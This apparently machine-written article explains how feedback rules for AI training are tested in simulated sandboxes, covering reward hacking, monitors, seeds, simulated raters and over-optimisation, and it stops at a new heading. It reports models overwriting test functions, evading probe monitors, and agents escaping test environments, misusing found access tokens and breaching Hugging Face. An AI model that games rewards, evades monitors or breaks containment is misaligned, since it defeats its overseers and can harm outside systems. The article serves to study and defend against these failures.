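# Testing feedback rules for AI training in simulated sandboxes

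## What a feedback rule is and why it is tested in simulation

Developers shape modern AI systems partly through feedback. A system produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and training then makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A *feedback rule* specifies what receives a score, who gives the score, and what the score changes. Some rules act on a model during training. Others act on the company that built it, for instance through the way an evaluator publishes its test results. The effects build up over many rounds, and some surprise the people who wrote the rule. Researchers therefore test rules in a *sandbox*, a closed, simulated environment where they can change the rule and watch what happens without affecting real users or systems.

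### One training loop, step by step

The usual way to train a language model on scores is reinforcement learning, a family of trial-and-error methods that adjust a system so as to raise a number, the *reward*. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, used it to train Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, to write Python programs. Their loop runs like this:

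1. The trainer draws 16 programming problems (the prompts) from a set of 992.
2. The model writes 16 separate answers to each problem, 256 in all. Each attempt is a *rollout*. The answers differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
3. A program scores every answer. Code that compiles earns 0.5, and code that also passes all the tests earns a further 3.0.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the better answers become likelier and the worse ones less likely.
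5. The loop starts again with new problems. After 400 steps the model has written about 102,000 answers.

Step 4 uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which defines "better" by comparing each answer only with the other answers to the same problem. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one answer out of 16 passes the tests and receives a reward of 3.5, while the other fifteen merely compile and get 0.5. The mean is 0.69 and the standard deviation 0.73, so the passing answer has an advantage of about +3.9 and each of the others about −0.26. If all sixteen receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem at that step.

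Large developers use the same loop at a larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which the model produced 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, or more than five million answers over 10,400 steps. The model's accuracy on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The update does not depend on why an answer scored well. In the coding environment of Wong and colleagues, the problem text mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. If the model writes its own run_tests(), it replaces the real tests, and a wrong program then earns the full 3.5 reward and the same large advantage as a correct one. Getting a high reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task is called *reward hacking*. The model ended up doing this in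 every training run on the standard problem set without a countermeasure.

### Four feedback rules

The scoring program above is only one kind of feedback rule. The table sets it beside three others.

| Feedback rule | What receives a score | Who gives it | What the score changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function | Whether an answer meets a fixed test, such as passing unit tests | A program | The model's parameters |
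| Monitor penalty | Whether an answer looks like cheating or other unwanted behaviour | A second model or a detector | The reward, or whether the rollout stays in the training data |
| User ratings | Whether people like an answer, or prefer it to another | Users or paid raters | The model's parameters, often by way of a learned model of their taste |
| Institutional rule | A developer's results on benchmarks (standard test sets) or in an audit | An evaluator or regulator | Sales, funding and legal duties, and through them what the developer trains next |

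A reward function is most dependable when a program can check the answer. Guo and colleagues scored mathematics, coding and logic problems with fixed rules rather than learned scoring models, because they had seen such models be exploited through reward hacking in large runs. A *monitor* helps compensate for flaws in a reward function by flagging suspicious rollouts, which the trainer then penalizes or discards. The monitor can be exploited too, since the model now trains against it as well.

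No program can check whether an answer is polite, clear or good advice, so developers rely on people's judgments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard method. Raters compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the AI to produce answers with higher predicted scores. Lambert calls this reward "at best a proxy objective", because what people prefer at a glance can differ from what serves them. The best-known case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, after which the model began flattering users.

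The institutional rule belongs in the same table because it has the same three parts. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) study one such rule in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, which is whether an evaluator publishes or withholds a benchmark's questions and the weight each skill carries. Developers allocate their training budgets according to what they believe the benchmark rewards, so the evaluator's choice can change the next generation of models even though the evaluator never edits their parameters.

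These rules also differ in how widely their effects spread before they influence later training. In a *closed loop*, the model's outputs affect the feedback or data on which it is next trained. Reinforcement learning is always closed in a narrow sense, since the model trains on its own scored answers. *Reinforcement Learning based Recommender Systems* (Afsar, Crump and Far, 2021) follows the field's standard textbook in making this the first defining trait of reinforcement learning. But as Lambert points out, standard training from human feedback takes its prompts from a fixed dataset, so the model's answer does not determine the next prompt. With live users, a flattering answer can affect later prompts, because the person who enjoyed it may come back, ask for more flattery and rate it highly. In the still wider loop that Dave and colleagues describe, scores influence which models customers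 choose and where investors put money, and the money pays for further training.

### Why a test of the finished model is not enough

A made-up example shows what we miss if we judge a feedback rule the obvious way, by training a model under it and testing the result.

If 1% of a model's rollouts exploit some flaw before training, and each update raises that share by half, the share after *n* updates is 1% × 1.5ⁿ. It is 1.5% after one update, 7.6% after five, 38.4% after nine and 57.7% after ten. The share reaches 50% at *n* = ln 50 / ln 1.5, or about 9.6, so the behaviour first passes half of all rollouts at the tenth update, a step researchers call the *onset*.

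To a fair first approximation, an exploit's share of answers grows in proportion to its current share, because the algorithm can only reinforce an exploit that appears in the sample, and a more common exploit appears more often. The growth must eventually slow because the advantage of each exploiting answer shrinks as the exploit spreads. Under the GRPO formula, that advantage is +3.9 when one of sixteen answers uses the exploit, but only +0.26 when fifteen do.

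Under a second rule, the same behaviour grows by a tenth at each update and passes 50% at update 42. Under both rules, a test before training finds the exploit 1% of the time, and a test after 60 updates finds it dominant. An evaluator who saw only those results would call the rules equally bad. Yet if a developer stopped training at update 30, the model would exploit the flaw 17% of the time under the second rule and nearly always under the first. Neither test measures this difference in *training dynamics*, the way behaviour changes from step to step.

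The starting rate is also a poor guide to when onset will come. If the exploit grows by half with each update, starting at 0.1% instead of 1% delays onset by only six updates, to update 16. So a model that starts with a tenth as much bad behaviour as another can reach onset long before it if the behaviour grows faster.

Real runs behave similarly. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs on coding problems and found that a model with a higher initial rate of hacking sometimes took substantially longer to reach onset. One starting model reached onset at quite different steps when the researchers changed the order of the problems, the number of rollouts per problem or the size of each update. In one of their environments, programs with hard-coded expected outputs were at first much rarer than ordinary faulty programs but eventually took over. These experiments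 mostly varied the training recipe while keeping the reward fixed, so they provide evidence that the path matters but less evidence about which reward to choose.

Wong and colleagues did vary the rule. One of their monitors was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The model first learned hacks that the probe had never been able to recognise. Its internal activity shifted in a way that lowered the probe's score only after hacking had become dominant. Someone who examined only the final model would find both kinds of evasion but could not tell which came first, and the order matters for deciding when to step in.

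How long a rule applies can matter as much as its wording. In the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues used rewards based on predicted human preferences only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because they had found that longer use may lead to reward hacking.

### What the simulation adds

Watching a real training run or a live product from start to finish would also reveal dynamics, but researchers can seldom change only the feedback rule in real settings. Between two releases of a chatbot, the training data, the users and the competition all change along with the feedback. In a sandbox, the researcher can hold these other factors constant.

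*Simulations in Recommender Systems* (Bernardi, Batra and Bruscantini, 2021) compares ways of testing a recommender system from the standpoint of a company, Booking.com. Live experiments on users are the most realistic, but a company can run only a few at a time, each can be expensive, and experimenters can't vary users' tastes or the state of the market. Estimates from logged data are cheap and don't expose users to an untested system, but they become weak when the new system behaves very differently from the one that collected the data. This is a problem for testing a new feedback rule, because the rule is meant to change behaviour. A simulation can vary anything its designers have modelled, such as how long users take to respond, and can do so in many parallel runs.

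Repetition matters because chance can change the result of a run. Wong and colleagues ran each experiment ten times, each with a new *seed*, the number that fixes a run's random choices. On an easier set of problems, with no monitor, 60% of the runs ended in reward hacking. A team that ran this experiment only once might have reported that the rule was safe or that it was broken, depending on the seed.

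A sandbox also has a *ground truth*, the correct label for each behaviour, which the designers know because they built it in. When the coding model overwrites run_tests(), the researchers can still run the original tests, which the model can't reach, to see whether the program works. They can then count the hacks that the reward scored as successes. Similarly, Dave and colleagues' simulation of institutions stores each developer's true capabilities, which none of the simulated companies, customers or regulators can see. Outside a sandbox, nobody has a full set of correct labels, so an undetected hack looks like a good answer.

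The drawback of simulation is lower *fidelity*, which is how closely a simulated part matches the real thing. A flaw that researchers can label perfectly is probably simpler than the flaws that matter in deployment, and Wong and colleagues acknowledge this about their own environments.

### From recommender systems to language models

The closest predecessors of these sandboxes are simulators for recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or product to show. Google released one, RecSim, in 2019. In *RecSim*, Mladenov and Hsu (2019) explain that researchers mostly tested recommenders on static datasets, which record what people chose under an old policy and do little to predict how they would behave over time under a very different one. RecSim replaces the dataset with artificial users. Each has traits such as interests and satisfaction, picks from the items on offer, and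 may change after consuming one. The designers wanted to isolate one aspect of human behaviour at a time, and copying it faithfully was not an explicit goal.

By 2021, simulation had a wider range of uses. *T-RECS* (2021) offered social scientists a common framework for simulating how recommenders affect society, partly because deployed systems were proprietary and outsiders could not experiment on them. Mladenov and Hsu presented a successor to RecSim in *Flexible, Scalable, Differentiable Simulation of Recommender Systems with RecSim NG* (2021), and gave the gap between simulation and real applications as a reason for it.

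In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to language models trained on human preferences. They replaced the human raters with other language models and called the result "a simulation sandbox". Saving time and money was a large part of the motive. Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the project, estimated that a simulated run of the whole process takes 24 hours and costs $200, while human ratings take weeks and cost thousands of dollars.

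AlpacaFarm also had a different purpose from RecSim. Dubois and colleagues wanted researchers to develop a method in simulation and then use it with real human feedback, so they had to show that the two settings rank methods alike. Dave and colleagues cite RecSim in taking the older view that a simulator need not be faithful to a live system, and they offer their results as hypotheses for others to test. Anyone judging a sandbox study needs to know early whether it aims to suggest hypotheses or predict real results, because a simulation good enough to suggest a mechanism may be far too crude to forecast an outcome.

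### Two other meanings of "sandbox"

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) traces in detail the older and more familiar uses of the word "sandbox". In computer security, a sandbox restricts an untrusted program's access to files, networks and privileges so that it can do little damage. Testing a feedback rule may also require this kind of sandbox, since a coding model's rollouts are programs that somebody has to run. But we can't learn about the rule from isolation alone, because an experiment on a perfectly sealed machine can still be badly designed.

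A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial of a product, often in the real world, whereas in a simulated sandbox a researcher changes a rule. Regulatory sandboxes come from financial regulation, where Britain's Financial Conduct Authority let firms try out new products under set conditions. The European Union's AI Act provides for similar schemes under a competent authority. Singh and colleagues note that legal scholars warn against treating a company's participation in such a scheme as proof that its product is safe or lawful.

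## Designing the test: the question, the comparison runs and the closed environment

Designing a test starts with the claim it is meant to support, because that claim determines how much of the real world the sandbox has to reproduce.

### Five kinds of claim

Claims about a feedback rule fall into roughly five levels of strength. Each level requires all the realism needed for the levels above it in the table, plus something more.

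| Claim | Example | What the sandbox must get right |
|---|---|---|
| An effect can occur | A model trained under this rule can learn to overwrite its tests | The learning method, and an opening for the behaviour |
| Direction | A monitor penalty lowers the rate of cheating | The main pressures on both sides, including the model's chance to learn evasion |
| Ranking | Discarding flagged answers works better than penalizing them | The relative strength of those pressures under each rule |
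| Timing | Cheating passes half of all rollouts near step 100 | The speed of learning, which depends on the starting rate, the difficulty of the tasks and the training settings |
| Rate in the world | 2% of users' requests will get a cheating answer | The mix of tasks, users and flaws in deployment |

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two small models permission to rewrite the code that grades them, to make reward hacking easy to observe. They state that production systems don't usually look like this. The artificial set-up can still show that hacking can emerge without prompting, because one clear case is enough, but it can't be used to estimate how often deployed models hack, because the researchers decided how easy hacking would be.

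A simulator can get every absolute number wrong and still rank the rules correctly, as long as its errors affect all the rules about equally. If an error favours one rule, the ranking may be wrong. For instance, a designer might simulate a 90% accurate monitor by taking the correct labels and flipping one in ten at random. Wong and colleagues built such monitors and found that they restrained hacking at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy, because random mistakes give the model no pattern to exploit. A sandbox with only random-error monitors would therefore make penalties look better than they are.

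Small changes of wording can move a claim from one row to another. "Cheating starts earlier under rule A" is a ranking, which may still hold if the learning speed is unrealistic, whereas "Cheating starts around step 100" requires a realistic one.

### The comparison runs

Suppose a team wants to show that penalizing flagged answers reduces cheating on coding problems and still lets the model learn to code. Training one model under the penalty can't show this. Wong and colleagues compare each candidate rule with three baselines, each of which excludes a different mistake.

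Testing the model before this round of training shows which behaviour was already there. In one environment, a medical chat, agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis earns half the full reward. The model sometimes agreed even before this round, so a team that looked only at trained models would attribute all of this agreement to the reward.

In the next comparison run, the team trains a model with the scoring flaw removed to see how much it can improve. If it doesn't improve, the problems may be too hard or the training method may not work, and the team can't tell how much its rule reduces a model's skill.

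The team also has to train with the flaw in place and no remedy. If hacking never appears in that run, a low hacking rate under the penalty is not evidence that the penalty works.

These baselines help in interpreting the run under the candidate rule. When Wong and colleagues penalized answers that a larger language model had judged suspicious, the trained model performed slightly better than the untrained one and far worse than the model trained without the flaw. When they used a probe as the monitor, the trained model performed slightly worse than the untrained one. Comparing penalized runs only with unpenalized ones would have hidden how little useful skill the training had added.

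Some rules need an extra baseline. A run that bases the penalty on ground-truth labels shows the best that any monitor could do in the same role, which helps a team decide whether to improve the monitor or the way the penalty is applied. A rule that discards flagged rollouts also leaves the model with less training data, so a careful team would add a run that discards the same number at random.

Every run also needs the same evaluation. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book of lessons from training runs on one or a few graphics processors, calls for evaluating the trained and untrained models with the same script. In Verma's own tests, a trained model with 14 billion parameters beat its baseline by 16.7 points when both always chose the most likely next word, but scored 23.6 points below it when the evaluation let both reason at length first.

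### Measures to fix before the first run

To judge success, the team needs a measure of skill that is separate from the reward and that the model can't raise by hacking, because hacking raises the reward even when skill doesn't improve. In one of Verma's runs, a search agent's reward held steady at about 0.50 while its accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

Wu and Tang test each trained model twice. They leave the grading code writable when they count hacks, so that hacking is possible, and lock it when they measure skill. *HACKTRACE* (2026) describes another method: rewarding a model for passing visible tests, then checking its answers against hidden tests that never count toward the reward.

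A third approach is to measure skill only in games where the model didn't hack. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploitable flaws in text games and reported a hack rate alongside a "hack-free win rate", the share of games won among those without a hack. But most of the models they tested hacked more on harder games, so the remaining games are probably easier than average, and the score may overstate the skill of a model that hacks whenever it gets stuck. Locking the flaw so that models can't exploit it, then replaying all the games, avoids this problem.

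The team also has to define a failed run. Wong and colleagues count a run as hacking if exploiting answers outnumber correct ones, or if the share of correct answers falls below half its starting level. Under their heaviest penalty, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers, because this helped the model lower the monitor's score. Without the second condition, those runs would have counted as successes.

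A team should make these choices before seeing the results, because otherwise it can usually find a measure on which its favourite wins. Verma compared four methods for stabilizing training. COMBO had the highest accuracy at step 40 but came fourth on the highest reward reached within 100 steps, partly because it never completed all 100. Both measures are valid, but they suit different questions. A team can also write down the result it expects, which makes the test a preregistered forecast.

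### How many seeds

Suppose 6 of 10 runs go wrong under rule A and all 10 go wrong under rule B. Wong and colleagues got these proportions in their unmonitored runs, though from an easier and a harder set of problems rather than two rules. The gap looks convincing, and a team might well report that rule A works better.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of so uneven a split if the rule made no difference. Of the 20 runs, 4 stayed clean. If chance alone had decided which ones, all four would belong to rule A with probability

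C(10,4) / C(20,4) = 210 / 4,845 ≈ 0.043,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The mirror image, with all four under rule B, is equally likely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.087. That misses the customary threshold of 0.05. Ten seeds per rule barely separate 60% from 100%.

It is better to do this sum before buying the computing time. If rule A's true failure rate is 60% and the other rule's is 100%, a test with ten seeds per rule reaches the threshold only when at least five of rule A's runs stay clean. That happens 37% of the time, so the experiment would probably miss the difference. The chance of detecting a real difference, called the test's *statistical power*, rises to 78% with 15 seeds per rule and 95% with 20. Smaller differences need far more runs. Detecting a difference between 60% and 80% with the usual 80% power takes between 80 and 90 runs per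 rule.

A yes-or-no verdict leaves out most of what happened in a run, so the team can learn more from the same computing time by recording when the behaviour began. In the experiment that compared easier and harder problems, hacking began on average 70 steps later on the easier set (p < 0.001). If the behaviour never begins during a run, there is no onset step to average. The team should enter that run as "later than step 400" and use statistical methods made for such data, because dropping it would understate the delay. The behaviour may also begin only after the run ends. Wong and colleagues checked this by extending their runs on the easier problems from 400 steps to 800, and the hacking rate on test problems changed little.

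For a measure on a continuous scale, such as accuracy, Verma gives the standard formula for the number of seeds per rule:

n ≈ (z_α + z_β)² · 2σ² / Δ²

Δ is the difference the team wants to detect, and σ is the standard deviation between seeds. The z-values, 1.96 and 0.84, correspond to a 5% threshold and 80% power. With a σ of 5 percentage points, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 16 seeds, a 3-point difference about 44 and a 2-point difference about 99. Many published gains of two or three points are based on one to three seeds.

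The σ has to come from independent training runs. Fluctuation between steps within a run and the error from a short test are different quantities, though the test error also matters. Verma puts the 95% margin at about 16 points either way for a test of 36 questions and 4.4 points for one of 500. More questions make the estimate for one trained model more precise, but they don't show how another seed would have turned out.

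A small pilot can show which measures are noisy. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes training a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. The standard deviation between seeds was about 4.4 points, larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe in the study. Across the same three seeds, the model always reasoned in Greek, but the share of answers missing the required final line ranged from 3% to 41%. Three seeds would therefore be enough to support a claim about the language, but far too few for one about the final line.

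Pairing the runs can also help. The team gives both rules the same list of seeds, so that both runs in a pair get the same problems in the same order, and compares the results within pairs. In *HACKTRACE*, using 16 paired seeds narrowed the interval around a 2.1-point difference between two penalties to between 0 and 4.4 points. Pairing helps more the longer the two runs stay similar, and they start to diverge at the first update where the rules disagree.

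### The boundary of the environment

Singh and colleagues argue that a sandbox "fixes an experimental boundary". The boundary determines which parts of the world the experiment includes, what the researchers can change and record, and which harms they can contain. Singh and colleagues write that if researchers don't state the boundary, readers tend to make the most favourable assumption, for instance that the tasks in the test cover everything the system will meet. Stating the boundary means saying how real each part of the environment is.

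| How a part is represented | Example | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | A language model plays the user | Whether real users would react the same way |
| Mocked | A fake payment tool returns "success" | Real errors, delays and consequences |
| Read-only | The model can open stored web pages but change nothing | What happens when the model acts on what it reads |
| Live | The model uses the real website | Little about that site on that day, but nobody can repeat the run exactly |

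Mocking the environment lets a program detect with certainty when a model has used a planted flaw, because every action passes through the mock. The program will not detect an exploit that nobody planted. Roth and colleagues gave their models a mock filesystem with eight commands and hid answers and faulty code in it.

A test environment has to stay closed even when a mock fails. In October 2026, Anthropic described an evaluation in which a research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, and the model then submitted the real form. The environment should have ended the task once the copy was unavailable, and the model should not have been able to reach the real form.

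Read-only access to live sites can still cause harm. In another of these cases, Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in a file that a public property map sends to every browser, and used them to query data that normally costs money, without changing anything on the server.

Singh and colleagues also propose using the boundary to limit the claim. They grade each aspect of a sandbox as strong, moderate, weak or absent, and a claim can be no stronger than the lowest grade among the aspects it depends on. For example, when agents complete tasks on copies of websites with mocked tools, the logs are excellent and the runs are repeatable, but real consequences are absent. Under this rule, a high score shows that the agent can complete the benchmark but gives no support for letting it act on a user's real accounts.

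One objection is that the verdict depends on which aspects the analyst calls necessary. Singh and colleagues would take these aspects from a safety standard where one exists, as it does for cars. They concede that the choice is easier to dispute for tool-using agents, which have no such standard. The rule also gives a sandbox with one gap the same grade as a sandbox with six, so it is more useful for finding the gap that matters than for measuring sandbox quality.

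Replaying recordings is a middle option between using a mock and using the real system. OpenAI tested a new monitoring system by replaying a small set of internal deployments in which a model had taken misaligned actions, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of them. The situations were real, and few simulations are as realistic. But because OpenAI picked cases with known misaligned actions, the replay can't be used to estimate how often such actions occur. A recording also doesn't show how the environment would have responded to actions the original model never took, and a new feedback rule will tend to produce such actions.

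### Keeping the environment closed, and what that costs

In 2026 AI agents got out of several test environments, some of which had never been closed. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left an environment connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the model's instructions had described a simulation without internet access. In another case OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox through a software vulnerability and breached the AI platform Hugging Face.

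Harm to outsiders is reason enough to prevent escapes, but an escape also spoils the experiment. According to Wong and colleagues, the agents in the Hugging Face case were trying to get the answer key to a benchmark. Once a model can fetch the answers, its score no longer measures how well it does the task, and any rule that rewards the score also rewards the escape.

In October, OpenAI cut live internet access for training its most advanced models, and Anthropic cut it for all internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards are reliable. This may not be enough. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had already reduced the links to its training environments, keeping some for metrics, logging and authentication. When it had AI agents attack these services, the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks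 internet access over security risks*. A team should therefore treat the equipment that records an experiment as part of its boundary, and test that boundary from inside, with the same tools the model will have, before trusting a diagram or an instruction in the prompt.

Containment can also affect the feedback the model receives. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In a training run, ending a task early usually changes its reward or removes the rollout, so the model learns from the classifier as well as from the rule under test. The team should keep any such classifier identical across all the comparison runs and count how often it fires in each.

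Closing the environment can slow research and rule out some evaluations. OpenAI wrote that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic moved some public evaluations offline and gave up others. A closed environment is also less realistic. Stored pages don't change, nobody answers messages, and submitting a form has no effect, so the model can't learn what would happen next. The model may also notice that its environment is unusually static.

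How much the lack of internet access matters depends on the claim. A coding environment with a flaw in its tests doesn't need the internet, so cutting the connection barely weakens a claim that hacking can occur or that one penalty works better than another. But a claim about how often an agent will misuse real websites can't be tested directly without them. A team studying that question can collect evidence later from supervised deployment, or make a weaker claim. Opening the sandbox to get a better estimate is hard to justify after the events of 2026.

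### What to write down

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023) offered an early template in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*. They proposed that anyone who deploys a system that learns from feedback should keep a running document on what the system optimizes and why. The document has six sections: basic details of the system, the intent behind the optimization, the institutions and people it affects, the implementation, the evaluation, and the plans for maintenance.

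Several of its questions suit a sandbox test. The section on intent covers which measures are part of the reward, which are only monitored, and why the latter were left out. The evaluation section covers how the specification compares with alternatives and how far offline results support conclusions about the deployed system. The maintenance section covers events that would reopen the report and includes a changelog, which the authors consider the main difference from earlier kinds of documentation. A model card, for example, describes a model at one moment, so it can miss effects of a feedback rule that appear only after months of use.

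Gilbert and colleagues were writing for deployed systems, so their template gives little room to seeds and comparison runs. Singh and colleagues offer a more experimental list. They would keep the scenarios and seeds, the versions of all software, the logs, the ground-truth labels, the exact faults or attacks that the researchers introduced, and the approvals. With both templates in hand, the record for the coding example might begin like this, before any training:

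- Claim: for this model and this flaw, penalizing flagged answers lowers the share of runs that end in hacking.
- Runs: the untrained model, then training without the flaw, with the flaw alone, and with the flaw and the penalty. Each kind of training uses the same 20 seeds.
- Failure: hacks outnumber correct answers, or the share of correct answers falls below half its starting level, within 400 steps.
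- Skill: the share of 500 unseen problems solved with the test code locked.
- Boundary: programs run for real on a machine with no network connection; there are no users, and the flaw is one the researchers chose.
- Reopen if: the model, the problem set or the monitor changes.

Afterwards the team adds the result of every seed, including runs that crashed, and notes any breach of the boundary. Each score should appear next to the conditions of its evaluation. Verma has two evaluations of the same version of a search agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, with average scores of 30.8% and about 23.1%. Verma does not know why they differ. This version ranks first in both, so Verma keeps the ranking but does not quote an average.

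## Simulating the raters who score a model's answers

Testing a feedback rule that depends on people's judgments in a sandbox takes thousands of those judgments for every comparison run. Paying people for all of them would use up most research budgets, so researchers simulate the raters.

### Two ways to replace a rater

A researcher can show a language model a prompt and two answers and ask which answer is better. The researcher can instead use a fixed scoring model to score each answer and pick the one with the higher score.

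People don't always choose the same answer when they repeat a comparison, but a fixed scoring model does, so researchers often turn its scores into probabilities. Under the standard Bradley–Terry formula, answer A beats answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. An answer that scores one point higher wins 73% of the time. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) simulates raters this way, using a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. *DxHF* (2025) adds a setting for how consistently the simulated rater picks the better answer. If that setting multiplies the score difference, an answer that scores one point higher wins 50% of the time at a value of 0 and 95% at a value of 3.

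With simulated raters, a team can easily vary which answers get labels, the number of labels, their noise, the number of raters and the rule that combines their votes. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares ways of choosing pairs of answers, using a language model as the rater, but does not aim to replace human judgment fully. All these raters have fixed preferences, unlike users whom the model can influence.

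### AlpacaFarm

Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm in 2023 with models that are now long out of date, but their work is still instructive because they ran the same experiment with simulated raters and with crowdworkers.

The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small open model, on 10,000 example answers. The model then wrote pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions, and raters chose the better answer in each pair. There were 13 simulated raters: five ran on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on an older OpenAI model, Davinci003. Their prompts differed, and two of the GPT-4 raters had instructions to prefer long or short answers. For training, the researchers also flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate people's inconsistency. They did this by replacing half the labels with random ones, half of which would match the original label anyway. This also halved the cost of labeling.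 An experiment cost about $70 with simulated raters and $3,150 with crowdworkers.

The simulated raters agreed with the majority vote of three people on 65% of pairs, compared with 66% for another person. But the main test was the ranking of training methods. The table shows how often each system's answers beat those of Davinci003.

| Method | Simulated raters | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm | 46.8% | 55.1% |
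| Best-of-1024: write 1,024 answers, keep the one with the highest reward | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration: train on answers picked by best-of-n | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 52,000 example answers | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 example answers | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred answers | 36.6% | 37.9% |

Across eleven systems, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, where 1 means the same order. That figure overstates the simulation's accuracy, because the eleven include GPT-4 and the raw LLaMA model, which almost any judge would put at opposite ends. Among the six systems in the table, which Dubois and colleagues trained themselves, the correlation was 0.94, meaning that one neighbouring pair changed places. Two other methods did badly in simulation and were never tested with human raters, so nobody knows whether people would also have scored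 them poorly.

The ranking carried over to human feedback better than the settings did. PPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model had to be ten times as large with human feedback as with simulated feedback.

### The result that low-noise raters hid

Training can raise a reward model's score while the quality of the answers falls, which researchers call *over-optimisation*. With human feedback, AlpacaFarm's models improved for a while and then got worse as training pushed the reward higher. When a single GPT-4 prompt supplied the labels, the decline did not appear. With those labels, best-of-1024 also looked much better than PPO, although people preferred PPO. A team relying on this rater would have trained for too long and chosen the wrong method, even though the rater agreed with people at least as well as the pool of 13 did.

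The likely reason is that the single GPT-4 rater was too consistent. One of its labels differed from the majority of three others about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people. A reward model can learn such consistent labels well, which leaves fewer errors for training to exploit.

Adding variation brought the decline back, mostly because of the random flips. Performance kept rising as best-of-n chose from more answers when there were 13 different raters and no flips, but it rose and then fell when flips were added to the single GPT-4 rater's labels. A team that uses a varied panel of models without random flips may therefore still miss over-optimisation.

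AlpacaFarm didn't predict over-optimisation, because Dubois and colleagues tried several flip rates and chose 25%, the lowest at which the decline appeared. The resulting labels were noisier than people's, with a disagreement rate of 43%. It would be better to measure how often the project's own raters disagree and set the noise to match before looking at any training curves.

Training on realistically noisy labels also produces a worse model. In human evaluation, a model trained with PPO on the noisy simulated labels won 43% of comparisons, slightly below the 44% it won before that training. The win rate was 50% after training on labels from the single GPT-4 rater and 55% after training on human labels. The noisy raters are useful for studying a method, but the more consistent GPT-4 rater is a better choice for training a model to release.

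### One model as the true judge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had already found a way to trace the whole rise and fall without asking people. Their design has four steps:

1. A fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters plays the true judge. Its score, the *gold* reward, counts as correct by definition.
2. The gold model labels 100,000 pairs of answers, of which the researchers hold back 10% for testing.
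3. A smaller *proxy* reward model, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learns from these labels.
4. The researchers optimize a language model against the proxy alone. Along the way they also compute the gold reward, which never influences the training.

They measured how far the language model had moved by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the trained model gives every answer the same probability as the starting model and grows as the two diverge. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold reward under reinforcement learning closely followed

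R(d) = d · (α − β · ln d).

For best-of-n, the formula was R(d) = d · (α − β · d). For reinforcement learning, it was R(d) = d · (α − β · ln d), which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). In both, α determines the early gain, and β determines how strongly the proxy's errors pull the true reward down.

With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = e^1.5, or about 4.48. In the table, the proxy reward is assumed to rise by exactly 1 per unit of d, whereas Gao and colleagues found only a roughly linear rise at longer distances.

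| d | KL divergence | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 4.48 | 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 8.0 | 1.35 |
| 12.18 | 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |

Someone who saw only the proxy reward would choose the last model, which is no better than the one before training.

The formula also gives an estimate of the value of collecting fresh labels. Suppose the team stops at d = 2, trains a new proxy on the model's current answers, and does this for four rounds. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, both of which Gao and colleagues call simplifying assumptions, the true reward at d = 8 is 4 × 1.45, or about 5.8, instead of 1.35.

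Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that the formula still held. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Penalizing distance from the starting model worked like stopping training early, and it did not measurably increase true reward at a given distance.

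The gold labels contained no random noise, yet the true reward still fell, so noise can't be the only cause of over-optimisation. Anything that makes the proxy imperfect can contribute, including too small a model or too few labels.

### What newer experiments add

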